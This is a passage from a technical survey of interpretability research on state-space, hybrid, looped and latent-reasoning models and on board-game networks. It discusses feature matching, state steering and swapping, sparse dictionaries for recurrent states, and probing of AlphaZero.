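Here a_i lists the activations of Pythia's feature i over the million tokens, and b_j does the same for Mamba's feature j. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in perfect proportion.

The average score was 0.74. For comparison, Wang and colleagues matched Pythia against a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, which gave 0.76, and matched two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia, which gave 0.81. On this measure, replacing the transformer with Mamba made little more difference than retraining the transformer. The score may slightly overstate Mamba's similarity to Pythia, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so each match had twice as many candidates. Wang and colleagues report that matching in the opposite direction did not change their conclusion.

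The best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that is active only on a particular suffix or punctuation mark. Features for broader themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and a pair in that range might share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Scores also fell with complexity when the researchers compared the two Pythias, so the fall is not specific to Mamba. But features relevant to safety, such as one for deception, are likely to be complex, so the evidence of a match is weaker for them. The score also measures only when features are active, so two features that are active on the same words could still have different effects on the output.

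A similarity score with no such reference points can mislead. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98 per cent of the features in one layer of Mamba-130m align strongly with features of Pythia-70m. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens where both features are active by the number where at least one is:

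J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Nagaraj and colleagues counted any score above 0.35 as strong alignment, a threshold they chose after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41. They acknowledge that their categories only describe this observed range. Even at 0.41, if both features are active equally often, each is active without the other on about 42 per cent of the tokens where it is active. Two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance. Sparse features should be active far less often, which would lower the chance score, but the researchers give no scores for random pairs.

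The two models also differ in size, and their dictionaries differ more, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. A good match is easier to find in a larger dictionary. Nagaraj and colleagues also found that one Mamba feature was active on web addresses, hyphens and capitalised Spanish words, while its Pythia match was active only on times in tables. They hypothesise that Mamba's limited memory forces such mixtures, but its smaller dictionary could also produce them.

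An untrained network would be a useful control for studies like these. For example, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a small Mamba on stock prices, and sparse autoencoder features seemed to identify rising, falling and flat markets perfectly, with a score of 1.00. The score fell to 0.398 when they removed the inputs used to define those labels, along with a part of the training that taught the network to predict them. Features from a Mamba with random weights scored 0.364, and a simple classifier on the raw inputs scored 0.435.

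Wang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include an untrained network as a control. This omission might matter for their best matches, because a feature for a single word could arise even in an untrained network if its residual stream starts with that word's vector.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses "universality" to mean that a measurement stays steady from one text to the next, rather than that different networks are alike. It defines a universality score as U = μ/(1 + σ²), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the measurement across inputs. A high score is therefore not evidence that Mamba resembles a transformer.

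Their main result is an intervention on layer 20 of a 24-layer Mamba, which they identified as a bottleneck. They multiplied many of the layer's activations by two or five. Across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, this kind of scaling improved performance by 8.27 per cent on average. However, the target was broad, covering 590 of the layer's 768 subspaces. On an instruction-following benchmark, scaling the chosen target gave 72.5 per cent accuracy, the same as the unmodified model, while scaling other layers or subspaces lowered accuracy. These results show that the layer tolerates or benefits from amplification, but they do not explain what it computes.

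### The induction circuit in Mamba

Comparing circuits shows more about how a model works than comparing features. Wang and colleagues searched Mamba for the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mary Jones" and later "Mary", the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Jones" next.

Transformers do this with two attention heads. One copies information about "Mary" to the position of "Jones". When "Mary" appears again, the other head finds a position that carries this information and copies "Jones" from it. Mamba has no attention heads, but each of its layers moves information between positions in two ways. A short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and the recurrent state carries information over longer distances.

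The researchers found the circuit with path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change spread only along chosen routes. They replaced the recurrent state just before the second "Mary" with a state from a text in which a different word had followed the first "Mary". The score for the right answer fell most when they replaced the state at layer 17. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none. They then found that the information entered the layer 17 state one position after "Jones", where the convolution combined "Mary" and "Jones" into a single input to the state.

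Both networks therefore pair a word with the one before it, store the pair and look it up when the earlier word appears again. Mamba could have stored the pair at "Jones", and Wang and colleagues do not know why it stores it one token later. They saw the same delay in an early look at another task.

This is good evidence for the weak form of universality, in which networks share an algorithm but implement it differently. A researcher who knew the transformer circuit would have known what to look for in Mamba, but would still have needed new experiments to find it. Wang and colleagues describe the similarity qualitatively and do not measure how much of the behaviour each circuit explains, so their results cannot show whether the explanation of Mamba is as complete as the one for transformers.

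### How a recurrent layer stores what it reads

In many recent models, the state of a recurrent layer is a matrix that works as a lookup table. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, updates its matrix at each token as follows:

S_t = a_t (I − b_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + b_t k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

As in attention, the layer computes a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t from the current token. It stores the value under the key, and a later query that resembles the key retrieves the value. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The numbers a_t and b_t also depend on the token and lie between 0 and 1. a_t controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, and b_t controls how strongly it writes.

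Suppose the matrix is 2×2 and holds the value (4, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 2) under the key (0, 1). A new token arrives with key (1, 0) and value (0, 6), and the layer sets a_t to 0.9 and b_t to 0.5.

| Step | Stored under (1, 0) | Stored under (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the token | (4, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Erase half of what the new key points to | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Shrink everything to 0.9 of its size | (1.8, 0) | (0, 1.8) |
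| Write half of the new value | (1.8, 3) | (0, 1.8) |

A query of (1, 0) now returns (1.8, 3), a blend of the old value and the new one. A query of (0, 1) returns (0, 1.8), a faded version of the old value, even though the new token was unrelated to it. A query between the two keys, such as (0.6, 0.8), returns a mixture of both rows, (1.08, 3.24).

*SPARE* (2026), a paper on compressing these states, gives an equivalent form of the update. The layer subtracts the decayed old value from the new one and writes a fraction b_t of the difference. In the example, the old value has decayed to (3.6, 0), so the difference is (−3.6, 6). Adding half of that to (3.6, 0) gives (1.8, 3) again.

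Because every token changes the same matrix, stored values also interfere with each other as the text grows. A matrix with 128 rows can store at most 128 keys at right angles to each other. With more keys than that, some must overlap, and retrieving one value also brings back traces of others.

### Editing and swapping states

A researcher can change a recurrent model's state without knowing how to read it. Paulo and colleagues computed steering vectors from recurrent states in the same way as from the residual stream. In one example, they took the state produced by an instruction to write in French and subtracted the state produced by an instruction to write in English. They added half of the result to RWKV's state just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs, and the story came out in French. They made the edit only once, whereas steering through the residual stream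 usually adds the vector at every new token. Because the state is a compressed memory, they had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, but combining state steering with ordinary steering increased the effect only slightly.

Swapping whole states gives more precise results. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studied hybrid language models, which combine many recurrent layers with a few attention layers. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) for each attention layer. IBM's Granite 4.0 has 40 layers, of which four use attention and the rest are recurrent (Mamba-2). Each model was given a dictionary of eight entries, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key.

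Attention can look up the entry directly, so the recurrent layers might seem unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues first located the lookup in the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 by cutting the network off after each layer in turn. The shortened model did no better than guessing until it included attention layer 19. They then examined the three recurrent layers just before it.

They ran a prompt that asked about one key, such as "banana", and stopped before the last token. They then copied the recurrent states of those three layers into a run that asked about "ginger", and let that run process its own last token. The model gave banana's value 99 per cent of the time. Copying the states of two earlier groups of recurrent layers had no effect, and neither did copying the input to the three layers at the last token while leaving their states alone. So the states of those three layers carried the identity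 of the key being asked about.

A further test showed that the three recurrent layers build the query that the attention layer uses to search the dictionary. When the researchers recomputed attention with a query from a run without those layers, it picked the right entry in only about half of the prompts. With the original query and the keys from that run, it picked the right entry every time. For this task, Zeng and colleagues could therefore explain why attention picked one entry over another, which circuit tracing cannot do.

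Removing the three layers' recurrent computation had a smaller effect than swapping their states. The attention layer's share of attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers made up for the loss. A removal test alone would therefore have missed the mechanism in this model. The smallest models compensated less well. Removing the equivalent layers reduced accuracy to 13 per cent in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and to zero in a one-billion-parameter Granite.

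The researchers also swapped layers between the two model families. They removed the relevant recurrent layers from the one-billion-parameter Granite, which reduced its accuracy to 1 per cent, and inserted those from the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which raised it to 92 per cent. Linear maps translated between the two models' vectors, and neither model's weights changed. Accuracy stayed at 28 per cent or below when they inserted only a fitted linear map, or Qwen's layers with the recurrent part switched off. This is stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than correlated features are, because one model's layers could replace the other's. However, moving layers from a larger Granite into the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 restored accuracy to only 46 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the intact network cut off at the same layer.

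The mechanism was harder to isolate in larger models. In Qwen3.5 models with up to nine billion parameters, swapping one group of recurrent layers could redirect the answer. In the larger versions, no single group was enough, but swapping several together redirected 98 per cent of answers at 27 billion parameters and 75 per cent at 35 billion.

The task is artificial, and the attention layers still perform the lookup. A purely recurrent model would have to retrieve the value from its state, where all eight entries share one matrix. Copying a state also shows only that the information is somewhere in the state, not how the matrix encodes it.

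### A dictionary for the recurrent state

An ordinary sparse autoencoder, the obvious tool for breaking a state into parts, produces dictionary entries that need not have the same form as the model's writes to the state. Each token writes by adding the matrix b_t k_t v_tᵀ, which has rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector. In the example above, the write had (0, 3) in its first row and zeros in its second. An ordinary autoencoder would treat the state as one long list of numbers, so a dictionary entry could be any matrix. Such an entry may mix several writes, and a researcher could not substitute it for one of them.

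Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained an autoencoder whose entries are rank-1 matrices. Each entry is the product of a key-like vector, p, and a value-like vector, u. For one head of the smallest Qwen3.5, describing an entry takes 256 numbers, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted matrix of the same size.

Because each entry has the same shape as the model's own write, it can be tested as a direct replacement. At tokens where an entry was active, Young replaced the write with the entry, at the strength the autoencoder assigned to it, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from their original values. For comparison, he deleted the write without replacing it. Inserting the entry moved the probabilities less than deletion did at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions, taken from one head in each of three layers. In a similar test on Mamba-2-370M, with entries shaped to suit that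 model's update, the figure was 88.1 per cent.

An entry that only slightly resembles the original write can still do better than deletion, so the size of the improvement is more informative. In layer 9, the median disturbance was 0.40 with the entry and 1.09 after deletion, so the entry avoided most of the damage. In layers 1 and 17, about 70 per cent of the damage remained (2.07 with the entry and 2.82 after deletion in layer 1, and 1.82 and 2.58 in layer 17). Inserting a random rank-1 matrix was worse than deletion in all three layers, which shows that the entries had captured something about the direction of the write.

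The special shape may not be why the test succeeded. Young also trained an ordinary autoencoder, then reduced each of its entries to the closest rank-1 matrix. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5, this version beat deletion at 91.4 per cent of positions, compared with 91.3 per cent for the specialised version. On Mamba-2, the specialised version was ahead by about 6.5 percentage points. On RWKV-7, neither version did better than chance.

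Young also derived a formula for how a small addition to the state changes the score of a possible next word. In the notation used here, for an addition of ε p uᵀ, it is

Δscore ≈ ε × G × (p · q) × (u · w)

G is the product of the decay factors a_t since the addition, q is the query now used to read the state, and w is the direction in the layer's output that raises the word's score. If ten tokens have passed with a decay of 0.9 each, G is about 0.35. If ε is 1, p · q is 0.5 and u · w is 2, the score then rises by about 0.35. The formula leaves out the erasing step, so it should be most accurate when later keys point in different directions from p.

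Across eight dictionary entries, the formula accounted for a median of 98 per cent of the variation in measured changes (R² = 0.98). It did much worse outside this small set. When Young used it to design 2,000 single-position edits, it correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 84.6 per cent of them, but the predicted and measured sizes of the changes had a correlation of only 0.16. On Mamba-2 and a larger Qwen3.5, its predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average change every time.

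Stronger edits did change the small Qwen3.5's output. Young chose words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th and wrote the direction for each into three consecutive states at three times the usual strength. The chosen word then appeared in every continuation, up from a third of them. Young says that, to his knowledge, this is the first steering of its kind in a recurrent layer, but Paulo and colleagues steered recurrent states in 2024. The same procedure had no effect on Mamba-2.

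Two other results make the dictionary less useful for explanation. Only 316 of the 2,048 entries for the main head were ever active on the validation text. When Young retrained the autoencoder from other random seeds, fewer than 1 per cent of entries reappeared in nearly the same direction. The entries fell into similar broad groups each time, but a researcher would have to label them again after each retraining. Because the individual entries change with the seed, it is doubtful that they are units of the model's own computation.

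The test also failed on a larger model, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, where the entries beat deletion at 48 per cent of positions, no better than chance. This autoencoder reproduced the state more accurately than the one for the smaller model, so poor reconstruction does not explain the failure. Young concludes that accurate reconstruction and usable entries are separate goals, and that larger models may need a training objective that rewards entries for resembling actual writes.

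### Information stored by size

Sparse autoencoders and linear probes both assume that a network represents each piece of information as a direction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes small recurrent networks that do not fit this assumption. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units, an older design whose state is a single vector, to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The state at the end of the input therefore had to hold the whole sequence.

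The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. They tested this by searching for such subspaces and swapping their contents between two runs. If the third position had its own subspace, swapping its contents should change only the third symbol. The swaps worked almost perfectly in the largest networks and never in the smallest. Subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring symbols explained the medium-sized networks but not the smallest, which still repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences correctly.

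A clue came from the gates that control how much of each new symbol enters the state. In the small networks, these gates closed gradually, so each symbol went in at a smaller scale than the one before. A decimal number works in a similar way: the 3, the 5 and the 2 in 352 share one quantity, and their sizes distinguish them. To change the symbol at position j from A to B, the researchers added a scaled difference between two learned vectors:

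h′ = h + r_j (e_B − e_A)

The vectors e_A and e_B are the same at every position, and only the scale r_j changes. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because reading an inner layer requires first peeling off the larger ones. The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended sequence.

| What the edit assumes | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
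| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A scale for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A researcher using only the linear methods would have found no trace of information that the smallest networks clearly had. The problem shrinks in larger networks because they give each position its own directions. That is encouraging for language models, whose states are much bigger. But those states also have to hold far more than nine items, and this experiment doesn't show how large a state needs to be.

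Gated DeltaNet also calls for caution because its decay factor shrinks older writes, so the size of a stored value may depend partly on how long ago the model wrote it. Methods that do not search for feature directions, such as the fixed-point analysis neuroscientists use on recurrent networks, may avoid this problem. Until researchers test large models for codes of this kind, failing to find information in a recurrent state with a linear probe is weak evidence that it is absent.

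## What changes when a transformer repeats its layers or reasons without words?

Repeating a transformer's layers does little harm to interpretability by itself. Probes and patching still work, most looped models go through stages familiar from ordinary transformers, and researchers could follow a calculation step by step in one small looped model. Replacing written reasoning with vectors does more harm. Researchers can often decode plausible intermediate results from these vectors, but they have much weaker evidence that the answer depends on those results.

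### Two ways to keep reasoning inside the network

A looped transformer sends its internal vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, e), for t = 1 to r

F is the block, h_t is the set of vectors at all positions in the text after loop t, and r is the number of loops. Some models also feed the original input, e, back in at every loop, which is called input injection. A looped transformer repeats its computation at the same point in the text and keeps a separate vector for every token, whereas Mamba repeats its computation from one token to the next.

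Looping adds depth without adding weights. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two ordinary layers at the start, a block of four that it repeats, and two more at the end. With 16 loops, the vectors pass through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers, but the model stores weights for only eight. The user can change the number of loops after training, for instance to use more computation on a hard question.

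A looped transformer can also send late results back to earlier layers without writing a token, because the output of the block's last layer goes back into its first layer. It can still write out its reasoning, but it can do more computation before it has to.

Another design keeps the usual layers, but during reasoning the model's final vector becomes its next input, in place of a generated word. Coconut and CODI both train models to do this, though CODI passes the vector through a small network first. After a fixed number of these steps, the model goes back to generating words and gives its answer. People call both this design and repeating layers latent reasoning, but findings about one may not hold for the other.

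### Settling into a cycle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four looped models on 256 school maths problems. Huginn, Ouro 1.4B and Parcae 770m had looped layers from the start of training. The fourth was a Llama model that other researchers had converted to repeat its middle layers. The team ran each model for 128 loops and, after each loop, measured how far its vectors were from their final values. The distance shrank quickly in Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, but Ouro's vectors kept drifting.

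In the models that settled, each layer of the block approached its own endpoint, so the vectors came to follow the same path on every loop. The attention patterns settled too. Blayney and colleagues prove that this must happen, because the same weights act on nearly the same inputs.

Input injection helps explain why some models settle. In a simplified version of the update, h_t = A h_{t−1} + B e. If A is the number 0.5, B e is 1 and h starts at zero, then h takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If A is 1 instead, h grows by 1 on every loop and never settles. When A is a matrix, h settles only if A's largest eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value. In the converted Llama it was 0.48. This account leaves out the nonlinear part of the update and does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale the residual stream.

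Ordinary transformers tend to mix information between tokens in some layers, build general representations of the text in others, and refine the predicted word near the end. Blayney and colleagues tracked the mixing with a score that is 0 when a layer attends to a single token and 1 when it attends equally to all earlier ones. Within one loop, Ouro's scores rose and fell much as Llama's do across all its layers. Parcae's scores resembled those of a version trained with only one loop. The converted Llama kept the original model's stages but repeated only the middle ones. Huginn did not match any ordinary transformer, which the researchers attribute to the way it rescales the residual stream at every layer.

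This repetition should make looped models easier to study, since a description of a layer on one loop may still hold on the next. But Ouro's stages drifted when the model ran for many more loops than in training, so an explanation of its normal behaviour might not hold for those longer runs. The mixing score is also coarse, because two layers can spread their attention equally widely but over different tokens.

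### Following a path one hop at a time

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) examines what a loop computes, using a task with a known answer at every step. The model reads the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and must name the node a given number of hops from a starting point. If 3 leads to 11, 11 to 6, 6 to 2 and 2 to 9, the node four hops from 3 is 9. Training did not explicitly require the model to compute the intermediate nodes 11, 6 and 2.

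The researchers compared a block of four layers looped eight times with an ordinary transformer of 32 separate layers. Both perform 32 layers of computation, but the ordinary model has eight times as many weights. At the first learning rate they tried, the looped model solved the task with all five random seeds and the ordinary model with none. At a lower rate, the ordinary model succeeded with four seeds, so the researchers could compare a working solution from each model.

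They trained a linear probe to find each node at each layer, with a probe trained on shuffled labels as a control. In the looped model, the nodes became readable one after another, a few layers apart. In the ordinary model, on four-hop questions, no node beyond the start was readable for the first 25 layers, and then all three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30. The looped model was therefore easier to follow on the same task and measure. But the nodes also became readable gradually in the ordinary model, without looping, when the researchers trained some of its intermediate layers to predict the next token.

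Hops did not always match loops one to one. On eight-hop questions, a 16-loop model took about one hop per loop with two of the three seeds examined. With the third, hops two to seven never became readable, although the model still answered correctly. A four-loop model took several hops in a single loop.

Sesodia and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these internal states by copying the ones near the answer from a prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. With two of three seeds, copying them after the second loop or later always produced the other prompt's answer. With the third seed, this took until the sixth loop. So the states determine which path the model follows, but they may hold more than the current node. If they held only the current node, a state copied from a prompt with a different cycle should make the model continue from the copied node along the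 cycle in its own prompt. This happened with only one of five seeds.

These models have at most 26 million parameters and perform only this task. Text rarely contains a correct intermediate answer to check against. Sesodia and colleagues do not claim that ordinary language training would produce the same gradual steps.

### One block with several jobs

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that loops with the same weights can perform different operations, depending on the vectors that enter the block. They froze a small model trained to follow paths through a graph, then learned linear adjustments to the vectors before one extra loop. With one adjustment, the loop moved one node further along the path in 99.6 per cent of cases, compared with 48.2 per cent without it. With another, it moved two nodes in 98.2 per cent of cases. The adjustments treat each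 token separately, so they could not have searched the graph themselves.

Another test used Ouro-2.6B, after some fine-tuning, on stories in which people pass a letter to one another. The model had to say who held the letter after eight transfers. It answered none of 256 questions correctly without an adjustment and 251 with one. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the adjusted run into the unadjusted one gave 248 correct answers. The choice of operation therefore depends largely on attention, which circuit tracing does not explain.

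### Looking for hidden steps in Huginn

Results from Huginn, a larger model trained on ordinary text, are less encouraging. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. It got only 19 per cent right. The researchers analysed 67 correctly answered sums in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits. If Huginn first computes 6 and then adds 1, "6" should rise in its ranking of likely words before "7" does.

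They saw no such order. Both numbers rose in the first few loops, with "7" ahead. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop, which might mean the model was revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues did not investigate further.

The results also depended heavily on the tool. Applied to the last layer of the repeated block, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse". When the researchers passed the same vector through Huginn's two closing layers before decoding it, the top words were digits. For the block's first layer, the logit lens gave digits, while decoding after the closing layers gave general words such as "answer". A researcher using only one of these methods could easily conclude that a layer held nothing about the sum.

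Extra loops did not make up for the lack of written reasoning. On GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, Huginn's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.11 per cent with 4 loops to 4.93 per cent with 32, then levelled off. With written reasoning, it scored 24.87 per cent under strict marking and 38.13 per cent under lenient marking. Huginn may therefore do little step-by-step reasoning internally, which would mean there was little such reasoning to find.

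But the lenses could also have missed hidden reasoning. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, the logit lens tracked every hop with only one seed for each number of loops, while linear probes usually found the hops. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) describes a 30-million-parameter looped model that solved chains of up to ten steps, although its intermediate results never appeared through its output layer. Lu and colleagues trained no probes and did no patching, and they say their results do not rule out hidden reasoning.

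*Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) describes a training problem in looped models called a "readout blind spot." Many transformers rescale a vector to a standard length before predicting a word, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) give the same prediction. The training loss therefore doesn't directly control the length, even though the residual stream carries it into the next loop. Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 and 129 million parameters to predict text after each of four loops. The final vectors reached average lengths of 39,207 and 56,051, compared with 44 and 77 when the output layer used the vectors without rescaling. Very long vectors make looping less useful, because each loop's correction barely changes their direction.

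The logit lens usually applies the same rescaling, so it cannot detect information stored in a vector's length. Csordás and colleagues' small recurrent networks did store information this way, so it is reasonable to worry that looped models might too. But in Sharma and Vu's models, the length seemed to carry very little information. Resetting every vector to the length it had after the first loop raised the prediction loss by only about 0.0005. Their experiments do not show that looped models hide reasoning from people.

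### Vectors in place of written steps

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion than Lu and colleagues, but they studied models that reason without words rather than models that repeat their layers. They used the Coconut and CODI methods to train GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama to reason in six vectors.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed these vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when forced to respond before any latent reasoning, so they hardly needed the vectors. This casts doubt on earlier claims that Coconut solves such puzzles by using the vectors to explore many paths at once. On maths problems, the models did need at least some of the vectors, so the researchers looked for reasoning there.

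In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus, and the task is to find her total time. When the researchers applied the output layer to successive vectors, the top entries included the two subtotals, 30 and 40, and the answer, 70. They then took the ten highest-ranked words at each position and searched backwards from the answer for a complete correct solution. They found one in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and in 24 to 36 per cent of wrongly answered ones. For comparison, they also searched for solutions borrowed from other problems, and the best of five turned up only 2 to 8 per cent of the time.

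The search could also use numbers from the question. When it couldn't, the rate fell from 93 to 65 per cent for Coconut on GPT-2, and to between 8 and 17 per cent for the other three models. Those three mostly stored the result of a step, not the numbers that went into it.

The backward search works only if the researcher already knows a correct solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried a second method, which guesses each step from the vectors, changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes as expected. For Coconut on GPT-2, this produced a full solution for 93 per cent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and 67 per cent when it had to pass all three. Success was up to 49 percentage points lower for Coconut on the larger Llama. Both methods show that the vectors carry information about the problem, but the researchers acknowledge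 that neither shows that the model uses the decoded steps to reach its answer.

### How much the words were worth

Researchers can test whether a model's answers depend on its reasoning by substituting reasoning from another problem. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on a model that feeds its final vectors back as inputs. Replacing the model's written reasoning changed 95 per cent of its answers, while replacing its latent vectors changed 2.5 per cent. Removing the vectors altogether changed more answers than replacing them did, at 10.7 per cent.

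Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe the vectors as faithful encodings of reasoning steps. They point out that small edits aimed at a particular answer changed up to 24.1 per cent of answers, and that 48.3 per cent of the swaps pushed the model towards the other problem's answer. The edits show that the vectors can influence the answer, but not that they normally determine it. And about half of the swaps might push in that direction even if they had no consistent effect.

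*CALR* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in a model that reasons with visual latent states. Removing or randomising those states cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, so the model's performance depended on them. Yet replacing them with states from a different problem left accuracy at 0.42. A removal test alone would have suggested that the model was reasoning in these states.

Training may recover some of the lost readability. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a looped model trained so that its output layer can read correct reasoning steps from its internal vectors. Its accuracy was 70.0 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for a version without that training. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) pairs latent reasoning with a trained decoder that turns it into text. The decoder recovered every intermediate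 result in order on about half of the questions. When the researchers edited a question to change an intermediate value, the model's answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in earlier latent models.

Even so, replacing written steps with vectors makes a model's reasoning much harder to interpret than the small change in architecture would suggest. Anyone can read written reasoning. It can misrepresent what a model does, but swapping it changed nearly every answer in Chang and colleagues' test. Reading latent reasoning takes a search or a specially trained decoder, often gives an incomplete solution, and may recover steps that the answer does not depend on.

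For now, latent reasoning is also less accurate than written reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer the same maths problems either way, and written reasoning was more accurate by 3.5 to 29.3 percentage points. Their decoding results may also be unusually favourable, because Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. A model that developed latent reasoning without such examples may be less likely to store its steps in a form that the output layer can turn into words.

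## What do chess, Go and Othello networks represent?

Networks trained on board games represent much of what a human player looks for in a position, such as where the pieces stand, who is ahead and what is under attack. Linear probes can often recover this information, even from networks that learned without human games or text. The evidence is good for chess and Othello but limited for Go. For more abstract concepts, researchers have mostly shown that the information is present, without testing whether the network uses it.

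### Why board games make good test cases

The dispute over hidden reasoning in Huginn was hard to settle because nobody knew which intermediate steps the model took, if any. Board games remove some of this uncertainty because the rules determine the exact state of the board after every move, so researchers can check a probe's prediction for each square. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, adds that chess, unlike language, has a finite list of legal moves in each position and strong programs that can evaluate any position.

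*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier researchers had found human-like concepts only in networks that learned from human data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, instead learned only by playing against itself.

AlphaZero uses a convolutional network, not a transformer. Each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, and, like a transformer, the network adds each layer's output to its input. If probes find human concepts in AlphaZero, neither training on human text nor attention can be the reason.

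### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A tree search then uses these outputs to choose a move, but McGrath and colleagues studied only the network.

To look for king safety, the researchers first needed a number for it in every position. They took it from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation formula. One part of the formula scores how safe each king is, and the value c for a position is White's score minus Black's. They used other parts of the formula in the same way, including those for threats and mobility, and added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

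For each numerical concept, they trained a linear probe on 100,000 positions from human games, choosing w and b to minimise

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations at one layer, and the penalty makes the probe rely on few of them. They then scored the probe on 30,000 other positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where ĉ is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average value of the concept. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time.

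The researchers repeated this at each of the 20 layers and for copies of the network saved over a million training steps. The results show the layer and the training step at which a probe can read each concept. The scores at layer zero and step zero serve as controls, showing what a probe can read directly from the board and from an untrained network, respectively.

Many concepts became readable at around 32,000 training steps. From then on, their scores typically rose over roughly the first ten layers and levelled off. In their longer 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation reached an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts never became readable, and many of these involved pawns. The penalty may be part of the reason, because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, and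 a probe limited to a few activations may miss some.

The preprint also tests how well six Stockfish concepts together predict AlphaZero's own estimate of the result. Material balance, roughly which side has the more valuable pieces, mattered from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the main difference between the versions at 32,000 and 64,000 steps was their understanding of king safety. His judgement suggests that the probes tracked something that affected play, but it does not show that the network used the particular directions found by the probes.

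The probe's most extreme errors on Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search will find the capture, but AlphaZero's network seems to have taken it into account. This hints that the network looks ahead, an ability researchers later tested for directly in another chess network, Leela Chess Zero.

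Threats and material imbalance became less readable in the later layers of the trained network. The network may use this information and then discard it, or it may convert it into a form that a linear probe cannot read.

McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure only correlation. They explain that an intervention would be hard to interpret because changing one chess concept in a position usually changes others, and editing the activations directly might put the network in a state that no real position produces.

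### Concepts that players lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people do not have. Probing requires researchers to define a concept in advance, which they could not do here.

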